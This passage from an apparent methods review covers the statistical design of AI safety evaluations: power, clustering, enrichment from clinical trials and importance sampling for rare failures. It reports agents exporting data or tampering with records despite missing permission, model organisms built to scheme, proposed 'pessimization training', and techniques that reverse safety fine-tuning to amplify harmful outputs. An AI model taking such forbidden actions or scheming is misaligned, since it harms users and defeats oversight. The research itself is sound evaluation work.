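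The audit assumes the same harm rate for every suite, although XSTest measures unnecessary refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Its figures therefore show what a test of each size could detect, not how good the suites are. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power. Setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes far fewer answers than comparing two models, since 299 answers with none harmful rule out a rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence.

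Low power matters most when a study finds no effect. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six models acting as agents would call forbidden tools, such as one that exports patient records. They also tested whether software that blocks such calls makes models attempt them less often. No model's rate of attempts changed significantly, and the largest change was 4.5 percentage points. But each model had only about 252 trials per condition, enough to detect a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points with 80% power. They therefore conclude that they could detect no deterrent effect, but they don't rule out one too small for the study to detect.

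The 252 trials were three repetitions of 84 combinations of scenario and wording, but the test treated them as independent. If repetitions of the same combination had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2 and the detectable difference would grow from 12 points to about 17. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that ignoring this correlation can make standard errors too small. The test also did not account for the same 84 combinations appearing in both conditions, and ignoring this pairing tends to make standard errors too large. Which error is larger depends on how much the effect varies between scenarios.

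Cartagena and Teixeira's findings about system prompts are better supported. Adding a safety reminder raised the share of GPT-5.2's trials without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Of the 18 comparisons between prompts, 16 were significant after correction for multiple testing. When they kept only one repetition of each combination, 13 of the 16 remained significant, including the effect of the safety reminder in all six models.

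### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

*Clustered standard errors* allow for correlation between rollouts without requiring a model of its cause. For an average harm rate, the analyst subtracts the average from every rollout's score and adds up the results within each cluster. The analyst then squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of rollouts. If the rollouts in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. In the simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), clustered standard errors were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as naive ones, depending on cluster size and the strength of the correlation.

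The clusters should match the unit of randomisation, so when each model belongs to one arm, the model is the cluster. If all models have the same number of rollouts, the result is almost the same as reducing each model to one harm rate and comparing the rates, as Jose and Stastny did before their permutation test. A *cluster bootstrap*, which Chandrahas (2026) includes in the library *evalci*, resamples whole clusters instead of single rollouts. Both methods tend to understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, so a small panel needs a t-test or a permutation test on the models' rates.

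A shared random seed is a less obvious source of correlation between test cases. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared repeated evaluations of the same undefended agents. When one seed governed a whole evaluation, the variance in attack success rate between repetitions was 1.7 times what independent test cases would produce. Giving each case its own random key reduced the ratio to 0.9. When the study planted artificial defences in the results, a randomisation test with six repetitions per arm detected a three-point effect every time, whereas a standard paired test with one repetition per arm detected it 29.5% of the time. Much of that gain comes from having six times as much data, and all the results come from twelve repetitions with one agent.

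A *mixed model* estimates the sources of variation separately. For rollout i of model j, a suitable form is

y_ij = μ + θT_ij + u_j + v_jT_ij + e_ij,

where y is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, T is 1 under the intervention, and θ is the average change in the harm rate. The random term u_j is the amount by which model j's baseline differs from the average, v_j is the amount by which its response to the intervention differs, and e_ij is rollout noise. The analyst can add a term for each stratum and another for each scenario. If each model is in only one arm, the data can't separate v_j from u_j, and the analyst has to leave it out. If the same models are in both arms, omitting v_j gives a standard error that covers only the models in the study.

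Mandujano Reyes compared six models on the same 1,497 exam questions and found that the standard error depended on the choice of random terms. With a random term for subject area alone, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points, about what it would have been if each model had answered different questions. Adding a term for the individual question reduced it to 1.30, because the analysis could then account for all six models having answered the same questions. In an early version of his simulation, the software estimated both random variances as zero, which turned the mixed model into an ordinary regression. A team should therefore check the estimated variances before trusting the standard error.

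A linear mixed model is also an approximation for yes-or-no outcomes, and it is least accurate when harm is rare. A logistic mixed model fits such data better but estimates an odds ratio, so the analyst has to convert its predictions into harm rates and average them over the population.

The formulas above are only approximate for a small, skewed panel, so simulation is a sensible check before the team commits its budget. *Empirical Power and Sample Size Calculations for Cluster-Randomized and Cluster-Randomized Crossover Studies* uses simulation to plan a trial of medication incentives in which only eight employers' health plans were available. It simulates 500 data sets for each combination of effect size and patients per plan. An AI team can draw models from the bands estimated in its pilot, apply the assumed effect, run the planned analysis on each simulated trial and count how often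 the result is significant.

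## Enrichment: testing where failures are common

Neyman allocation still puts 78 of its 267 runs per arm in the low band, where almost nothing goes wrong under either condition. A team that mainly wants to know whether an intervention works at all could leave those runs out. Drug developers often do something similar, called enrichment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines enrichment as using any patient characteristic to choose, in advance, a study population in which a drug's effect is easier to detect than among patients in general. It covers three strategies: reducing noise, selecting patients who are likely to get worse (*prognostic enrichment*) and selecting patients who are likely to respond to the drug (*predictive enrichment*).

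### Reducing noise

Researchers reduce noise by leaving out patients whose measurements fluctuate or who are unlikely to take the drug. In the Physicians' Health Study, doctors took a placebo for 18 weeks before randomisation, and researchers excluded about a third of them because they reported missing pills. Adherence among the rest was 90% over five years.

An AI team could run its pilot twice under the control condition and drop any hosted model whose harm rate shifts between runs, as seemed to happen within a day to the model that Cooper and Velásquez tested. The team has to drop these models before assignment. The FDA rejects excluding patients who adhere poorly after randomisation, because they differ from other patients in ways that affect the outcome, even when they are taking a placebo.

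Exclusions that depend on a model's behaviour are easy to introduce by accident. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested 12 models as office agents that handle payments, customer records and access rights. They left out 174 runs in which an agent asked for verification and the simulation had no scripted reply. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered some models' share of correctly handled task pairs by up to 7.7 percentage points. In a trial of an intervention that makes agents ask for verification more often, the same rule would remove more runs from the intervention arm than from the control arm.

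### Selecting models that fail often

Prognostic enrichment increases the absolute effect of an intervention by raising the harm rate that it has to reduce. With one outcome per run and 80% power, the number of runs needed to detect a halving of harm in each of the three bands is:

| Band | Harm rate, control to intervention | Risk difference | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% to 0.5% | 0.5 points | 4,670 |
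| Middle | 10% to 5% | 5 points | 432 |
| High | 50% to 25% | 25 points | 55 |

The first two rows match the FDA's example of a drug that halves mortality from either 1% or 10%. By the same reasoning, an AI team testing an intervention against fraud would choose Grok 4.3, which tampered with company records in 19 of 20 rollouts, over a model that never did.

The heart-failure drug enalapril shows how much enrichment can reduce the sample size a trial needs. Its first mortality trial enrolled only 253 very ill patients. In the placebo group, 44% died within six months, and the drug reduced mortality by 40%. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 participants, and they had to combine deaths with other events because too few patients died early.

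The relative effect of enalapril was also larger in the sicker patients, so severity predicted both risk and response. The guidance warns, however, that patients whose disease progresses fastest may respond less.

### Selecting models that respond

Predictive enrichment selects units on which the intervention is likely to work. The standard example is trastuzumab, which targets HER2, a protein that about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. It extended survival by about five months in patients with those tumours. Across all patients with metastatic breast cancer, the average gain would have been less than two months, which might not have justified the drug's damage to the heart.

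To do this with AI models, a team needs to know why a model fails as well as how often. Agents in Zhao and Lin's benchmark have to look up whether a requester has permission for an action, and in one experiment some of the requests included a reminder to check. In 24 of the 39 harmful runs without the reminder, there was no visible check. In 21 of the 30 harmful runs with it, the agent had the evidence and acted anyway. Language models assigned these labels and agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so the counts are rough. But they suggest that some agents fail to check and others act despite the evidence, and a reminder could only be expected to prevent the failure to check. Overall, the reminder raised safety by 0.3 points on simpler tasks and 2.3 on harder ones, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

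A very risky model can therefore be a bad choice for a trial. Suppose a reminder reduces harm from 50% to 45% in a model that usually doesn't use the evidence, and from 10% to 2% in a model that usually doesn't look for it. A trial would need 1,562 rollouts per arm with the first model but only 135 with the second. Similarly, the defence that Sakib and colleagues tested helped only against attacks through tool outputs, although attacks through tool descriptions succeeded far more often.

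The riskiest model can also respond most to an intervention. When Zhao and Lin put the authoritative facts about permission directly into the prompt, safety rose by an average of 8.1 points across three models. Most of the gain came from Seed 2.1 Turbo, which had the worst safety score of the 12 models in the main benchmark.

Trying the treatment first is another way to find responders. In the 1970s, developers of drugs for irregular heartbeat gave the drug to every patient, withdrew it, and randomised only the patients who had improved. This works only if the effect wears off quickly. It suits system prompts well because a prompt has no effect on later rollouts once it is removed. A team could try the prompt on each model for 20 rollouts, keep the models whose harm rate fell, and then randomise new rollouts. The new rollouts are essential because a model's harm rate can fall by chance. A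 model with a 50% risk that does not respond to the prompt still has an 8% chance of showing at least five fewer harmful rollouts out of 20 with the prompt than without it.

The result would also apply only to models that had already passed such a test, so a developer would have to try the prompt on each new model before relying on it.

### How much a targeted trial saves

Jiang, Freidlin and Simon (2007), in *Biomarker-Adaptive Threshold Design*, point out that a broad trial can miss a drug that helps only some patients, because everyone else dilutes the average effect. Simon, in *Use of Predictive Biomarker Classifiers in the Design of Pivotal Clinical Trials*, gives a formula for the cost of this dilution, which he derived with Maitournam. A *targeted* trial randomises only patients who test positive for some marker, while a *standard* trial randomises everyone. The ratio of their sizes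 is approximately

n_standard / n_targeted = f / (q + (1 − q)d)²,

where q is the share of patients who are positive and d is the effect in negative patients divided by the effect in positive ones. The expression inside the brackets is the average effect in the standard trial as a fraction of the effect in positive patients. If a quarter of patients are positive and the others gain nothing, the average effect is a quarter as large, so the standard trial has to be 16 times the size. The factor f allows for outcomes being more variable in one trial than in the other. Simon describes it as close to 1 unless the response rate under control is very low.

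A targeted trial must also screen n_targeted / q patients to find enough positive ones. The table shows both comparisons with f = 1. A value above 1 favours the targeted trial.

| Share positive | Others gain nothing: standard size ÷ number randomised | Others gain nothing: standard size ÷ number screened | Others gain half as much: standard size ÷ number randomised | Others gain half as much: standard size ÷ number screened |
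|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.33 |

The targeted trial screens fewer people than the standard trial randomises if negative patients gain nothing, but more if they gain half as much as positive patients. This disadvantage is greatest when positive patients are rare. In Simon's example of a cancer trial, a quarter of patients are positive and the drug halves their risk of death at any given time. If the drug has no effect on negative patients, a targeted trial with 107 patients has 90% power, while a standard trial with 427 has 45%. If it reduces negative patients' risk by 20%, the standard trial's power rises to 92.5% and targeting has no advantage.

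In the three-band example, q is 0.1 for the high band. The effect is 25 points in that band and averages 2 points in the other two, so d is 0.08 and the formula gives a ratio of 33.8f. But f is only 0.27 here, because outcomes vary much less at the population's average harm rate of 8.6% than at 50%. The ratio is therefore about 9, with 509 runs per arm for the pooled design against 55 for the high band alone. In AI safety the marker is often the baseline risk itself, so assuming f = 1 would exaggerate the saving.

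### What screening costs

The targeted trial needs 110 high-band runs in total. Since only one run in ten is in that band, the team has to screen about 1,100 candidates to find them. The pooled design measures the outcomes of 1,018 runs and screens none. If screening one run costs *s* and measuring its outcome costs *m*, the targeted design is cheaper when

1,100*s* + 110*m* < 1,018*m*,

which requires *s* to be less than about 0.8 of *m*.

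The calculation assumes that the candidates already exist, as live deployments do. If the team has to train each one, the targeted design requires 82 additional training runs. When a training run costs more than about 11 times as much as measuring its outcome, the targeted design is more expensive even with free screening.

It also assumes a perfect screen. Suppose the screen has 80% *sensitivity*, so it flags 80% of high-band runs, and 90% *specificity*, so it leaves 90% of the other runs unflagged. It then flags 17% of all candidates, and fewer than half of those belong to the high band. The harm rate among flagged runs is about 26% under control and 13% under the intervention. The trial then needs about 145 runs per arm, and the team has to screen 1,706 candidates to fill both arms.

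The last column of the table gives the highest screening cost at which each design is still cheaper than the pooled one.

| Design | Outcomes measured | Candidates screened | Effect estimated | Highest worthwhile screening cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1,018 | 0 | 4.3 points | not applicable |
| Neyman allocation | 534 | about 1,400 | 4.3 points | 0.35*m* |
| High band only, perfect screen | 110 | 1,100 | 25 points | 0.83*m* |
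| High band only, imperfect screen | 290 | 1,706 | 12.8 points | 0.43*m* |

A pilot of 20 rollouts sorts the bands more accurately than this imperfect screen, but it makes no sense if the outcome is a single rollout of the same kind, because the screen would take 20 times as many rollouts as the outcome. Screening is worthwhile when the outcome takes a lot of time or effort to measure, as with weeks of simulated work or an expert's review of a long transcript, or when the pilot results are already available. An enrichment design can also lose a great deal of power if the marker's cut-off is poorly established, according to the review *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*.

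Screening can also take a long time. *Biotechs dive deeper into targeted cancer research, despite costs* (Journal for Clinical Studies) describes a pancreatic cancer trial of AstraZeneca's drug Lynparza in which researchers screened more than 3,300 patients. Only 247 had the mutation they were looking for, and fewer still took part.

The designs estimate different effects, as the fourth column of the table shows, and this matters more than the cost. The pooled and Neyman designs estimate the average effect across all runs, which is 4.3 points. The trial with the perfect screen estimates the effect in high-band runs, which is 25 points. The trial with the imperfect screen estimates the effect in the runs that screen flags, which is about 13 points, so another team with a different screen would get a different figure for the same intervention.

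Reporting only the 25 points would make the intervention look almost six times as useful as it is for the average run. The FDA makes the same point about drugs, and asks investigators to report how many screened patients passed the entry test. A team can reweight the result to the whole population if it knows the share of runs that passed and has an estimate of the effect in the rest, but a trial that excludes the rest doesn't provide that estimate.

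### Choosing models and scenarios off the floor

Few AI safety researchers run a formal screen. They usually enrich by choosing models that misbehave often enough to study, or by changing the scenario until some models do.

In the main benchmark, Zhao and Lin gave each model 187 tasks that contained a forbidden action and repeated each task three times. The safety score is the share of runs in which the agent did not carry out that action. It ranged from 62.7% for Seed 2.1 Turbo to 99.1% for GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol. At 99.1%, a model has about five harmful runs out of 561, so an intervention has almost nothing to prevent. Zhao and Lin ran a follow-up experiment on 28 new tasks with six of the 12 models, which did not include the two safest.

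Leaving out the safest models did not prevent near-zero failure rates among the rest. When the records in the new tasks clearly denied permission, four of the six models had at most one harmful run out of 84. One of these was Seed 2.1 Pro, which had taken the forbidden action in almost 17% of runs in the main benchmark. A team should therefore screen its models on the tasks the trial will use.

Changing the scenario worked better. In another condition, Zhao and Lin removed the deciding fact from the records. The agent then could not establish whether it had permission, so it was supposed to hold back. On 27 matched tasks, the share of runs with the restricted action rose from 3.5% when the records denied permission to 10.3% when the evidence was missing. For Gemini 4, it rose from 1 of 81 runs to 18 of 162. If runs were independent, detecting a halving of Gemini 4's rate would take about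 3,780 runs per arm at the lower rate and 385 at the higher one.

Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 harmful runs with missing evidence. In the worst of them, the agent could export customer data only if the year's total stayed within a limit of 100,000 people. The records showed 8,000 people for October, but the running total for the previous nine months was missing. The agents exported the data anyway in 26 of 36 runs. In the other 23 tasks, the harm rate was 4.7% with missing evidence and 2.9% with a clear denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result of an intervention trial that used all 27 tasks would depend heavily on these four, and its effective sample size would be much smaller than the number of runs.

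Harder scenarios also change which kind of failure the trial measures. An intervention that makes agents follow written rules more closely might reduce how often they act against clear evidence but not how often they act without enough evidence.

Making a task more difficult does not always make it riskier. In preliminary work on a harder test set, Zhao and Lin used longer workflows, larger batches of records and conflicting sources of authority, but Gemini 4 took no forbidden action in 56 runs. In the third round, it failed on 5 of 26 task pairs, but always on the version in which the action was allowed, for example by refusing legitimate work or running out of space. These were development runs, and Zhao and Lin had not yet run the finished set of 14 tasks.

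### Building risky models on purpose

If no available model fails often enough, researchers can make one that does. Safety researchers call a model built to show a particular failure a *model organism*, after the laboratory animals that biologists use to study disease. Schreiber and Goldstein's models, which they fine-tuned on insecure code, are an example. Greenblatt describes another in *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong. He set out to use Claude 3 Opus to demonstrate scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, and he wanted the scheming to arise "somewhat naturally".

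Greenblatt has also proposed a more ambitious method, "pessimization training". A company would take its real training process and set everything that can vary to whatever seems most likely to produce a worrying kind of misalignment, while keeping the process one that a developer might plausibly have used. It might leave out alignment training, spend most of its reinforcement learning on tasks that reward sophisticated cheating, or include environments in which seeking power over a long period pays off, but it would not train the model directly to misbehave. The company would study the resulting model and presumably never deploy it. Greenblatt would like to see this done at close to the scale of the most capable models, although he thinks small versions could also be informative. He expects the best version to require a large number of new and varied training environments.

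Deliberately building risky models removes most of the need for screening. If a recipe reliably produces runs with a 50% risk, the team can train 110 of them instead of searching through 1,100 candidates. But an intervention may affect these models differently from models that became risky by accident.

Existing experiments give this objection some support, because different recipes produce models that would respond differently to the same intervention. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, models trained on insecure code became misaligned only after they had learned most of the task, whereas models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned much earlier. Stopping training early would therefore appear to work very well in the first group and poorly in the second. The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built also became much less accurate when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights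 instead of a small added set. If two artificial routes to misalignment differ this much, a natural route could differ from both.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. Brief fine-tuning may create a shallow failure that almost any further training would remove, which would make a weak intervention look strong. A team can check for this by adding an arm that receives the same amount of training on unrelated material. Pessimization training could have the opposite problem, since a model that has learned to misbehave in many settings may resist an intervention that would work on an ordinary model. Success on such a model would be encouraging, but if the intervention did not work, the result would be hard to interpret.

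Greenblatt's rule against training misbehaviour directly should make the models more realistic, because the failure would have to come from rewards and omissions that could occur in a real company. The models may still be unrealistic, because a real training process would rarely have every setting wrong at once.

For some failures, however, a model organism is the only available test. If scheming is rare or well hidden in current models, no affordable screen will find enough cases, and an imperfect model organism is more useful than a control arm in which no failures occur. The objection is much stronger when the failure also occurs naturally, as record tampering does. A team can then include a few naturally risky models in the trial and compare the relative risk in those models with the relative risk in the built ones. Until someone has made that comparison for a given failure, results from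 built models can reasonably guide which interventions to test further, but they are weak evidence of how much harm those interventions would prevent elsewhere.

### Changing the population during the trial

All of these methods require the team to decide in advance which models to include. An *adaptive enrichment* trial instead starts with a broad population and uses early results to decide which part of it to concentrate on. The FDA recommends considering this design when investigators are unsure how common a marker is, where its cut-off should be or how strongly it predicts the response.

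Its main example is I-SPY 2, a trial for women with newly diagnosed, locally advanced breast cancer. The trial adds experimental drugs to standard chemotherapy before surgery and compares them with chemotherapy alone. It proceeds as follows:

1. Doctors measure biomarkers of each patient's tumour when she enters the trial.
2. The trial assigns her to a treatment, using the biomarkers to identify drugs that are likely to work on her type of tumour.
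3. At surgery, doctors record whether she has had a pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue they examine.
4. Her result informs the assignments of later patients, so a drug that works on one type of tumour goes to more patients who have that type.
5. Drugs that perform well enough move on to larger trials designed to confirm the benefit.

*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) reports that nine of the 23 arms in I-SPY 2 advanced to larger trials. I-SPY 2 selects candidates for confirmation, so some of those nine drugs may not work.

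An AI team with several candidate interventions could do the same with models grouped by the reason they fail. The team might gradually assign reminders to check the records to models that don't check them, and stricter limits on tools to models that check the records but don't act on the information in them. Outcomes would arrive within hours instead of months, so the team could update the assignments often.

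Kojima, Sunami and Kuriki (2026), in *A Globally Calibrated Bayesian Optimal Phase II Design for Adaptive Enrichment Trials*, describe a simpler rule for one drug and one subgroup that the investigators define beforehand:

1. Before the trial, set the number of patients to be evaluated before each interim look, the minimum size of the subgroup and the number of responses below which to give up.
2. Enrol patients of every kind and count the responses at each look.
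3. If there are enough responses, continue with everyone.
4. At the first look with too few, stop enrolling everyone and examine the subgroup. If it is too small or also has too few responses, end the trial. Otherwise, enrol only subgroup patients from then on.
5. At the end, claim a benefit only in the population that was still enrolling.

To set the boundaries, Kojima and colleagues calculate the probability, given the data so far, that the response rate is no better than a benchmark. The trial gives up on a population when this probability exceeds

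1 − λ(s/N)^γ,

where s is the number of patients observed so far, N is the maximum, and λ and γ are positive constants chosen in advance. The threshold is close to 1 early on, so only strong evidence can stop enrolment, and it falls as data accumulate.

The rule gives an ineffective drug two chances to look effective, first in all patients and then in the subgroup. If each test had a 10% false-positive rate and the two were independent, the chance of at least one false claim would be 19%. The real tests share patients, so the increase is smaller, but Kojima and colleagues calculated that setting the two boundaries separately still pushed the overall error rate above its limit. They therefore set both together, to keep the probability of any false claim within the limit across a plausible range of subgroup prevalences.

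Their design compares one treated group with a fixed benchmark. An AI team should run a concurrent control arm, because a hosted model can change during the trial. The minimum subgroup size also matters a great deal in a population like the three-band one. After 100 runs per arm, only about ten in each arm would come from the high band. The expected difference there is 25 points, with a standard error of 21, so a decision to continue or stop at that stage would depend largely on chance.

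A team that doesn't want to change the population during the trial can test both populations from the start and divide the usual 5% error rate between them. Simon describes a plan he developed with Wang, in which the analyst first tests the effect in everyone at a stricter threshold, such as 3%, and if the result isn't significant, tests the subgroup at the remaining 2%. Testing the high band at 2% instead of 5% raises the number of runs needed per arm from 55 to 71. The team also collects data on safer runs, which it needs to find out whether the effect extends to them.

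Researchers also need to guard adaptive rules against informal changes. The FDA sees no need to adjust the error rate if investigators enlarge a trial only because the marker is rarer than expected and have seen only results pooled across arms. They must adjust it once they act on results broken down by arm. AI researchers often watch such results on a live dashboard. If they drop the safest models halfway through because the intervention seems to have no effect on those models, they have carried out an adaptive enrichment without setting its boundaries, and the effect they report will tend to be too large.

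## Oversampling rare failures and weighting back

An enrichment trial leaves out most of the population to learn about its riskiest part. A team can instead test many risky cases and some of the others, then correct for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose it tests 300 runs from the three-band population, 100 from each band, and scores one rollout per run. Under the control condition, it should expect 61 harmful rollouts, or 20.3%, more than twice the population's true rate of 8.6%.

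To correct this, the team weights each rollout by its band's share of the population divided by the band's share of the sample.

| Band | Population share | Sample share | Weight | Harmful rollouts | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 33.3% | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Middle | 30% | 33.3% | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| High | 10% | 33.3% | 0.3 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 61 | 25.8 |

Dividing 25.8 by 300 gives a weighted failure rate of 8.6%. In the intervention arm, the same weights turn a raw rate of 10.2% into 4.3%. Without the weights, the intervention would appear to reduce the failure rate by 10.2 percentage points instead of 4.3.

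The weighted control rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for 300 runs drawn at random. But a few unexpected harmful runs in the low band would change the estimate considerably, because each one moves it by 0.6 points, six times as much as a harmful run in the high band.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* applies the same correction to individual outputs. The analyst draws n outputs from a *proposal* q, a distribution in which failures are more common than in the distribution p of the model under study. The estimated harm rate is

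(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and p/q is the weight. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply them to get p and q for a whole output.

The weights remove the bias that oversampling introduces. The proposal produces an output x with probability q(x), and each occurrence counts for p(x)/q(x), so the output's average contribution is p(x), its probability under the model. Adding this up over all harmful outputs gives the model's true harm rate. If the proposal can never produce some harmful output that the model can, that output contributes nothing, and the estimate stays too low however many samples the team draws.

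A proposal that produces a failure too rarely is almost as bad. Suppose a model leaks a file in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, by email in 60% of cases and through a shared folder in the rest. The proposal leaks by email in 30% of samples but through the folder in only one in a million. An email leak then has a weight of 0.0002, and a folder leak has a weight of 40. About 1,999 of every 2,000 batches of 500 samples contain no folder leak. Each of these gives an estimate near 0.006%, which is 40% too low, with an apparent error of only about 7%. The remaining batch gives an estimate of about 8%, which is 800 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average across batches, but a team usually has only one batch.

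Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance of the estimate as

(μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where μ is the true harm rate, r is the share of the proposal's samples that are harmful, and χ² measures how far the proposal's mix of failures differs from the model's own mix. In the example, the expression in brackets is about 160,000, nearly all of it from the second term. For ordinary sampling it is about 10,000. The proposal fails 3,000 times as often as the model, yet its estimate has 16 times the variance.

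The sampled weights don't reveal the problem, because in the 1,999 batches without a folder leak, every harmful output has the same weight, as it would under a perfect proposal. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights cannot be used to verify that a proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

### Steering or retraining the model

Five methods from 2026 apply these ideas to language models, and they differ mainly in what they change to make failures more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) add a fixed vector to the model's activations while it generates text. They calculate the vector from the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples. To keep this altered model, the proposal, close to the original, they can mix the two models' next-token probabilities or switch to the original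 after a certain number of tokens. Tokens generated after the switch don't affect the weight, because both models assign them the same probabilities. They choose these settings on a tenth of the test requests and use the same proposal for every request.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 are enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one failure on average at that rate, and the comparison excluded requests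 with no failures in the ordinary samples.

Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of its prompt. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million, but a paraphrase raised it to 28%. A team that wants to estimate the risk across a whole scenario still has to sample many prompts.

Steering requires examples of the failure, which may be hard to find. Yang and colleagues avoid needing them in *iterative unalignment* by retraining the model to raise a substitute score, such as the probability of a telltale word. A penalty discourages the retrained model from moving too far from the original at any token, and it gets stronger when the observed weights become too uneven. The substitute score has to favour every important form of the failure, because the penalty cannot recover forms that the score misses.

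Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were a particular token appearing in a short text, because the true probabilities of such events could be calculated accurately. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method used less than 1/800 of the computation that ordinary sampling required.

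For common events, the training takes more computation than it saves. For three common words in a given order, which had a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. An estimate within a factor of ten is also far too coarse to show whether an intervention halves the harm rate, so comparing two arms would take many more samples than such an estimate requires.

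### Changing the tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, leave the model alone and change which tasks it receives. They used templates of school mathematics problems with slots for names and numbers, each of which generates about 100,000 problems. Their procedure is called the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw problems with every slot value equally likely, and record which ones the model gets wrong.
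2. Make the slot values that appear in the failures more likely, weighting each failure by p/q.
3. Draw new problems from the updated distribution, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Estimate the failure rate under the original distribution with importance weights.

Oversampling works when failures are concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template. But the median saving was only about 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and template with enough failures to analyse. That median is for the highest number of votes tested, with 10% of the final samples drawn from the original distribution.

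Kim and colleagues count a failure only when the majority vote over several answers is wrong. Voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. The 156-fold saving came from using 16 votes, while four votes in the same case gave almost no saving (1.06-fold). Safety studies usually score each rollout separately, so their savings would probably be closer to the lower figure. The method also assumes that slots contribute to failures independently, so it may perform poorly when harm requires an unusual combination of values.

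### Moving the budget to promising outputs

*Weighted Ensemble* sampling draws every token from the original model, so it needs no separate proposal distribution. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it from molecular simulation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model starts N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N, and pauses at fixed points. At each pause, the program groups similar partial outputs and gives every group about the same number of continuations. If a group contains a single promising output with a weight of 0.01 and is given ten continuations, the program makes ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. In a crowded group, it keeps only some of the outputs and divides the group's total weight among them. At the end, the estimated harm rate is the total weight of the harmful outputs.

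The estimate is unbiased for any grouping because copying and merging preserve each group's total weight, and the program chooses within a group in proportion to weight. Poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise. On a 33-million-parameter story model that wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, the best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later. It was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

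Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests. For Llama, the reference rate on a disinformation request was 2.6%. With 1,024 samples, Weighted Ensemble estimated 2.2%, and their version of the steering method estimated 1.8%. Each estimate is an average of only five repetitions, so the difference is suggestive at best.

### Reversing the effect of fine-tuning

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make failures common by reversing the effect of safety fine-tuning. They compare a model's next-token log-probabilities before and after fine-tuning, then shift the original model's in the opposite direction. A parameter α controls the shift. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and positive values give a model that fails more often than either.

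The method has three steps. Reichherzer and colleagues sample at several values of α without labelling the outputs, and use the change in token probabilities to pick a value α* at which failures should be frequent but not yet near their maximum. They then label about 1,000 outputs at α*, which gives a failure rate P* and, from the token probabilities of the failures, the slope s of its logarithm. Finally, they extrapolate to both models with

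P(α) = P* × exp[(α − α*)s].

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α* = 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot. If the slope s were 1.5, the model's estimated failure rate would be about 0.003%, and a slope 10% steeper would reduce that by more than half. Unlike importance sampling, the extrapolation is unbiased only if the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line.

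On Qwen3-8B, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. The tests covered security flaws in short pieces of code, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. As a cross-check, Reichherzer and colleagues also reweight the same labelled outputs by p/q. This does not require a straight line, but it can miss kinds of failure that the amplified model rarely produces.

The methods also differ in the access they require:

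| Method | What makes failures more common | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | A vector added to the activations | Model weights |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Retraining a copy of the model | Model weights |
| Cross-entropy search (Kim and colleagues) | A different mix of tasks | Ordinary answers |
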